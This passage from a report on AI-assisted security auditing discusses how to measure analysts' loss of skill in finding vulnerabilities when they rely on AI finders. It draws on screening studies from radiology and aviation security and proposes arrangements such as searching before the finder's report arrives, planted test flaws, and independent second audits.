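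Newcomers need a separate study because averaging their results with veterans' would obscure the effect on each group. Companies could randomly assign newcomers to start using the finder immediately, after six months of auditing by hand, or after a year of it. If each newcomer does one ten-flaw audit at the end of a year and the correlation is the same as before, detecting the difference between 25% and 35% takes about 62 newcomers per group. Companies might need several years of hiring to reach that number.

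Follow-up studies must test analysts without the AI tool. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues that used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. The paper estimates that after students adopted AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell. The students were not randomly assigned, so other differences may have contributed. Still, a school that looked only at homework would have thought its pupils were learning more. A company that judges junior analysts by the findings they file while using the tool could make the same mistake.

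Newcomers may also learn the tool's errors, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls "mis-skilling". To test for this, the researchers could include flaws that the finder tends to label harmless. If its users also dismiss these flaws when working alone, and the comparison group does not, the users probably learned this error from the finder.

### Planted flaws in everyday work

Formal tests are expensive, and analysts know when they are taking one. Airports avoid these problems with threat image projection. The X-ray system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. The screener gets immediate feedback and then examines the bag again without the fake item.

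Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million threat image projection events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared screeners' scores on the fake images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of those items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the fake images had nearly 50% higher odds of catching an item. Scores on fake images therefore give some indication of how well screeners detect real objects, although screeners caught a larger share of the fakes.

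A company could similarly plant flaws in code awaiting review. To measure deskilling, it would have to do this on days when analysts work without the finder, because a flaw missed while the finder is running could just as well be a sign of overreliance.

A flaw planted to test an analyst could reach customers. It is safest to plant it in a private copy of the proposed change, so that the original never contains it. Two people who don't review code should keep a register of every planted flaw, and an automatic check should block any release that contains one. Once the analyst has given a verdict, the company reveals the flaw and the analyst reviews the original. Nobody should plant flaws in software that other people maintain unless those people agree.

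Screeners can recognize some test images as fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images. About a third of the images had visible defects or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Scores can then rise because people learn to spot fakes. The airport's average score rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the images.

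Planting flaws also changes the search it is meant to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a rare letter T among Ls. The students missed fewer of the real Ts when the researchers mixed in extra ones and gave feedback on them. When there were two kinds of target, the students improved mainly at finding the kind that the researchers added more often. Analysts who keep meeting planted permission errors may likewise stay good at finding permission errors but get worse at finding everything else, and their scores on the planted errors would not show the decline.

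Individual scores take a long time to become reliable. At the airport, about 100 fake items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. An analyst who encountered one planted flaw every two weeks would need almost four years to reach 100. If analysts differ as much as the sample-size calculation assumed, about 21 flaws would be enough, but that would still take ten months. Buser and colleagues advise a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for the person, so companies should use these results to track teams, not to judge individuals.

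### Flaws that surface later

A company can also count the flaws that other people find in code its analysts have already audited. This count is the closest equivalent to interval cancers in breast screening, and it involves real flaws and ordinary work. But it also depends on how good the later searches are, and they have become much better. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026), a single company's AI system found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws that received 2025 catalogue numbers.

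Suppose analysts miss ten flaws in one year's audits and ten in the next year's. Other people find two of the first ten within a year, but they find six of the second ten in the same amount of time because they have a better finder. The analysts' misses seem to have tripled, although the analysts performed as well as before.

Researchers can remove most of this bias by comparing analysts who audited similar code in the same months but used the tools to different degrees. Alternatively, they can run one version of a finder over all the code as it stood after each audit. This applies the same test to every year, but it counts only flaws that the chosen finder can detect, so it would miss a decline in an analyst's ability to find other flaws.

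### Overlap between auditors

Biologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same method, capture-recapture, works for flaws. If one auditor finds *n*₁ flaws, another finds *n*₂ and they have *m* in common, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

If the auditors find 12 and 10 flaws, with six in common, the estimated total is 20. They have found 16 different flaws between them, so about four remain. This method doesn't require planting flaws, and the overlap also gives a catch rate for each auditor. The auditor who found 12 caught six of the other's ten, or 60%.

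The formula assumes that the auditors work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice some flaws are much harder to find, and this can make the formula show a rising detection rate when the true rate has fallen. For example, suppose a program has 20 plain and 20 subtle flaws, and two auditors each catch 80% of the plain ones and 20% of the subtle ones. A few years later, both still catch 80% of the plain flaws but none of the subtle ones.

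| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws each auditor finds | 20 | 16 |
| Flaws both find | 13.6 | 12.8 |
| Estimated total (really 40) | 29.4 | 20 |
| Estimated flaws remaining | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Flaws actually remaining | 13.6 | 20.8 |
| Estimated catch rate of each auditor | 68% | 80% |
| Actual catch rate | 50% | 40% |

The auditors have lost skill, yet their estimated catch rate has risen and the program appears to have almost no flaws left. If both auditors read the same finder's report, the effect would be similar, because the report would lead them to the same flaws. To detect deskilling from overlap, researchers therefore need auditors who work separately and without the tool.

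More auditors and better formulas improve the estimates somewhat. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested several models on inspections of requirements documents, which describe what a program should do, and recommended one that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. With fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. Most companies wouldn't pay for four independent audits of the same code, so the method suits an occasional check on an important program.

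### When the tool is unavailable

When a finder goes offline or a contract ends, analysts have to work unaided, even if no one planned a study. A company that keeps a sealed test program ready could give it to them then and compare the results with their scores from before they adopted the tool.

A short outage mostly shows how analysts cope with a surprise. They may postpone difficult audits until the finder returns, switch to another AI system or lose half the day to the disruption, all of which can change what they find without any loss of skill. An outage also tends to affect all of a supplier's customers at once, so the best comparison is with analysts at companies that use a different supplier or none. If those companies' results dip in the same week, the outage is not the cause.

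A withdrawal that lasts months is more informative because the disruption wears off and researchers can see whether skill returns. But companies rarely drop a tool at random. A company that cancels its finder to save money may also be cutting staff and training, and one that cancels because the finder performed poorly may have analysts who never relied on it much.

Companies can avoid most of these problems by scheduling the outages themselves. If they randomly choose which analysts work without the finder in a given week, demand and budgets won't affect who loses it, and the analysts who keep it can serve as a comparison group. Both groups would take the same unaided test at the end of the week. A week's break can't restore years of lost practice, but the results would show how much of any shortfall disappears after a few days without the tool.

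## Working arrangements that could preserve independent detection

Nobody appears to have tested whether any working arrangement helps analysts catch the flaws that a vulnerability finder misses. The nearest evidence comes mostly from studies of volunteers searching mammograms and clinicians judging written cases. It suggests which arrangements to try first, and it shows that warnings, the most popular remedy, do little when a tool reports nothing. People who use a tool can miss a target because they search less, take the lack of a mark to mean there is no target, or demand stronger evidence before acting. Each arrangement addresses only some of these causes.

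### Searching before the report arrives

An analyst who searches the code before opening the finder's report can't use the report to decide which code to skip. If the analyst also writes down every suspicion before opening it, there is a record of any that are later dropped. The procedure does less to keep analysts from raising their threshold for what to flag, because someone who expects a report may leave a doubtful suspicion off the list.

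AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes a laboratory test by Trafton Drew and colleagues, published in 2020. Thirty students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, with and without software that marked likely targets. When they used the software, they were much less likely to find a T that it had missed, especially when only 10% of the images contained one. Another 31 students saw the software's assessment of a spot only after selecting it themselves. The software's misses did not affect their performance, and it helped slightly when targets were rare. But software that assesses only the places a person has already chosen can't show what that person overlooked, which is the main use of a vulnerability finder.

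Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested a procedure closer to what a security team would use. Twenty volunteers without medical training viewed 1,000 mammograms in each of two conditions, and a tenth of the images contained a cancer. In one condition the computer's marks appeared with the image, and in the other, volunteers answered first, then saw the marks and could change their answer. They missed 29% of the cancers when the marks appeared at once and 21% when they answered first, with no clear change in false alarms.

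This is weaker support for searching first than it seems, because the improvement came from images on which the software had marked the wrong place. When a cancer had no mark at all, the case most like a finder reporting nothing, searching first made no clear difference. The improvement may also be partly an artefact, because volunteers said only whether a cancer was present. Anyone who saw a mark on harmless tissue and switched to "yes" got credit for a cancer they hadn't located. Volunteers who answered first also missed more of the correctly marked cancers (11% instead of 6%), perhaps because they stuck to their first answer.

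People may also skim if they know that help is coming. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which readers looked at less of the image on their first pass when marks would follow than when they had no software. Kunar considers the new results evidence against this "safety net" problem. But the experiment compared searching first with seeing marks immediately, not with having no software, so it can't show whether people skimmed.

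People who search on their own first can still defer to the AI afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents explained why they had changed their assessments after seeing an AI's output. Sometimes the AI had shown them something they had overlooked, and sometimes they trusted it more than their own judgement. Analysts should therefore have to give a written reason for dropping a suspicion that the finder did not report.

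Evidence from other fields is mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), making people decide before they see an AI's advice reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least for one-off decisions. But three measures intended to make people think harder failed in a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. That result is for overall performance and doesn't show how doctors did on the cases the AI got wrong.

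Analysts under time pressure have good reasons to abandon this order. In the earlier hypothetical program with 100 flaws, the unaided analyst finds 60, but the tool would have reported 40 of those, so two-thirds of the analyst's discoveries look like wasted effort. The developers at WirelessCar generally preferred to have the AI's review first, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective measures of this kind frustrating or cumbersome. People also skip optional steps. When Kunar let volunteers choose whether to check the marks after answering, they checked them for only 34% of the images. A team that wants analysts to search first should have the software hold back the report rather than rely on analysts to leave it unopened.

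Analysts should also withhold their notes from the finder until it has finished. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) concerns the influence of human input on AI, the reverse of AI's influence on analysts.

### Telling people how the tool fails

Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, gave 120 volunteers different descriptions of the same software. Telling people that its marks could cause them to miss a cancer had no effect. In two further experiments, Kunar and Watson gave some volunteers a much stronger warning, that the marks were often wrong and should be ignored. They told other volunteers that the marks were accurate and should be used.

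| Effect of the strong warning | Half the images had a cancer | A tenth of the images had a cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed when the mark was elsewhere | Fewer | No clear change |
| Cancers missed when there was no mark | No clear change | No clear change |
| False alarms on wrongly marked healthy images | Fewer | Fewer |

A warning gives people a reason to doubt a mark they can see, but when the tool misses something, there is no mark to doubt. Precise accuracy figures may not help much either. Bono told security analysts how often each kind of verdict from the agent was right, and they still missed nearly half of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites similar evidence from chest X-rays, where clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

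*AI Watchdog* cites evidence that explanations can lead people to accept more of an AI's advice even when it is wrong. In five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A finder's working demonstration meets this condition because rerunning an attack is quicker than discovering the flaw. Checking an explanation of why a function is safe usually saves no effort, because doing it properly means auditing the function.

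Confidence ratings have a better record. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), seeing the AI's confidence helped people rely on it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, while written and visual explanations made no clear difference. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, low confidence ratings made people trust the AI less and take longer, but their performance fell slightly. Because finders attach confidence ratings to the flaws they report, the ratings should mainly help analysts reject false reports.

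The wording of a negative result may matter more. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) had 152 volunteers search mammograms with software that could display a short message beside each image. About half saw a message only when the software flagged a possible cancer. The others always saw a message, which could be "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". Those who always saw a message missed more cancers and were more affected when the software failed to flag one. These were separate groups that may have differed in other ways, but a similar change to a vulnerability finder would be easy to try. Its reports could leave out labels such as "no issues found" and list the files and kinds of attack it did not examine.

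### Giving analysts what the tool handles badly

A team could leave memory errors mostly to the finder and make analysts responsible for permissions and business logic. A clean report on permissions would then give analysts less reason to cut back their search or drop a suspicion, because everyone would know it was weak evidence that the permissions were sound. Analysts would also duplicate fewer of the finder's results.

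This assumes that people work normally when a tool leaves part of the job to them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption with 259 clinicians, who judged written cases of patients with breathing failure. Each patient might need any combination of three treatments. The clinicians judged three cases alone and then six with an AI. For some of them, the AI replaced the predictions most likely to be wrong with a message that it "defers to you". The table covers the decisions for which the AI's prediction was usually wrong.

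| | Alone | AI's predictions shown | AI's predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed ones. They had confirmed in advance that a hidden prediction did not mean the patient was free of the condition. They may still have taken it that way, or the conditions the AI did mention may have drawn their attention. Everyone judged the unaided cases first, so fatigue could also explain part of the increase. Missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used such tools before and by 13 among the others, but this comparison was exploratory and the experienced group included more physicians.

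Analysts may therefore need a specific task as well as an area of responsibility. For the invoice program, they could list every request that returns customer data and who is allowed to make it. Completing that list would be hard without reading the code that the finder did not flag.

Giving the serious reports to senior analysts and the unflagged code to juniors may lead to more missed vulnerabilities. Patterson and Kunar advise against a similar division in breast screening, because less experienced readers may depend more on the software and so be more likely to miss a cancer it hasn't flagged.

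Any division of work can also go out of date when the finder changes. Suppose a program has 20 missing permission checks and 20 memory errors. The finder misses 16 of the permission flaws and two of the memory errors, so the company assigns its analysts to permissions. After an update, the finder misses six permission flaws and eight memory errors. It has improved overall, from 18 misses to 14, but the analysts are now looking for only six of the 14 flaws it misses, down from 16 of 18.

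A company should run each new version of its AI vulnerability finder on a private set of planted flaws, sorted by type, before deciding where analysts should search. It can easily add past flaws to the set, but someone has to check them. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) notes that labels are often unreliable when researchers identify vulnerable code directly from the changes that fixed it. Even a test with 20 flaws of each type would miss small changes in what the tool finds, so analysts should spend some of their time on randomly chosen code outside their usual area. This would also keep them in practice at finding other kinds of flaws.

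### Practising without the tool

Regular work without the finder is meant to prevent deskilling. It does not directly change how analysts search when they have a report from the finder, and nobody has tested whether it preserves their skill. Kjoelen (2026), in *The AI Shortcut Cybersecurity Leaders Should Avoid*, urges managers to balance automation with hands-on training, but this advice is not evidence that such training preserves skill.

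Aviation is the usual comparison. Autopilots do most of the flying on an ordinary airline flight, so pilots practise flying by hand and rehearse emergencies in simulators. This training shows that airlines take the risk of fading skill seriously, but not how much practice a security team needs. Pilots also get better feedback, because a pilot flying by hand soon sees the aircraft drift off course, while an analyst who overlooks a flaw usually gets no sign of the mistake.

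The closest evidence on detection comes from Wu's three radiologists, who apparently recovered after three months without AI. One day a week without the tool might do much less than that complete break.

Analysts practicing without the finder also need a list of known flaws to check their results against. The finder's report can supply the flaws it includes. For flaws the finder missed, analysts need planted ones, or ones that other people discovered after the finder had searched the code. These should vary in type, because otherwise analysts may improve mainly at finding one kind, as Becker's students did.

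A tool-free audit delays the AI finder's results but doesn't lose them, because the finder can still search the same code later. The main drawback is the analyst time it takes. One tool-free day in ten uses up to a tenth of the time available for confirming reports and fixing flaws, which is a lot for a team with a backlog.

### Adding a second searcher

A second analyst who sees only the code can't be misled by the finder's report. Kunar cites earlier experiments in which two people missed fewer rare cancers than one. When the two worked in separate rooms, they missed fewer because pairing offset people's usual reluctance to report a rare target.

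How much a second searcher adds depends on whether both tend to miss the same flaws. In the invented program described earlier, which has 50 plain and 50 subtle flaws, the tool misses most of the subtle ones, and the tool and an independent analyst together leave 30 flaws undetected. The table shows how many would remain after adding another searcher. Except in the second row, it assumes that the new searcher's misses are unrelated to the others' within each kind of flaw.

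| Added to the tool and one analyst | Flaws still missed |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 |
| The same tool again, with the same misses | 30 |
| A different model with the same miss rates | 26 |
| A second analyst | 19 |
| A tool that misses only half of the subtle flaws | 15 |

Real models probably overlap more than the third row assumes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models were more accurate or came from the same developer. Buying from another company reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people in other research. Forecasting differs from searching code, but the result is a reason not to count three models as three independent opinions.

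Overlapping errors are most harmful when models vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, though with 15 models some of those answers would be lucky guesses. A security team can avoid voting by testing every candidate flaw that any model reports, though it will have more false reports to check. In Yang's test, the six AI systems together found far more business-logic flaws than the best one did alone.

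A different detection method is useful only if it can find the vulnerabilities in question. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested the rule-based scanner CodeQL on 90 pieces of AI-written code with mathematically proven vulnerabilities, and it detected none. Language models that reviewed their own code recognised 70 of 89. CodeQL's errors may have been independent of the models', but it found none of the flaws they missed.

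The second searcher, even if it is a model, must also work without the first one's conclusions. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had 11 model configurations audit C and C++ functions along with notes from an analysis program. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, which gave the models a reason to stop looking. Compared with true notes about the same operations, these false notes reduced detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that falsely reported a check as missing never clearly reduced accuracy, because models tended to look for the check and find it.

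Telling models to distrust the notes did not reliably help. One wording raised accuracy by 18 points on the functions used to select it, but by only 7 or 8 points on new functions, which could have been chance. Checking each note in a separate step worked better, raising one model's detection from 54% to 66%, though a second model's rise from 78% to 84% could be chance. The false notes were invented for the experiment, so real tools might mislead models more or less. Still, a team can easily give a second model the code without the first tool's notes.

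People may be more willing to challenge an AI than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion from AI than one from a human. But final accuracy was lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% versus 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms. The study also cites a trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists. Cancer detection was maintained, but 38% more cases needed a further decision to settle a disagreement. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* points out that such decisions can correct an AI's error only if the human readers don't make the same error.

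A full second audit roughly doubles the cost of searching by hand. Most companies could afford it only for their most sensitive code and a random sample of the rest.

### What a team could try now

The easiest serious experiment is to delay the AI finder's report. In a random half of its audits, a team could keep the report closed until the analyst has searched for a fixed time and listed every suspicion. In the other half, the report would be available from the start. The team should record how long analysts spend in files the finder didn't flag, which suspicions they drop after reading the report, and how often someone asks to open it early.

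It should also count the flaws in each half that analysts catch and the tool misses, but a small team may find only a handful in a year, too few for a fair comparison. Search time will allow a useful comparison much sooner. If analysts whose reports arrive late don't spend any longer on unflagged code, the delay probably isn't worthwhile.

The team can remove "no issues found" labels from reports and keep a log of disagreements. Pesapane recommends that radiologists write one line whenever they overrule the AI or it overrules them. After a year, a similar log would show where a finder tends to fail on the company's own code, though it would leave out flaws that both the analysts and the finder missed.

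A second analyst could look for missed flaws by auditing a random one in ten programs without seeing the AI tool's report or the first analyst's notes. If these audits keep finding serious flaws, the company has good reason to pay for more independent searching. If many audits find nothing, the time may be better spent fixing known flaws, provided the analysts doing the audits are still good at finding planted ones.
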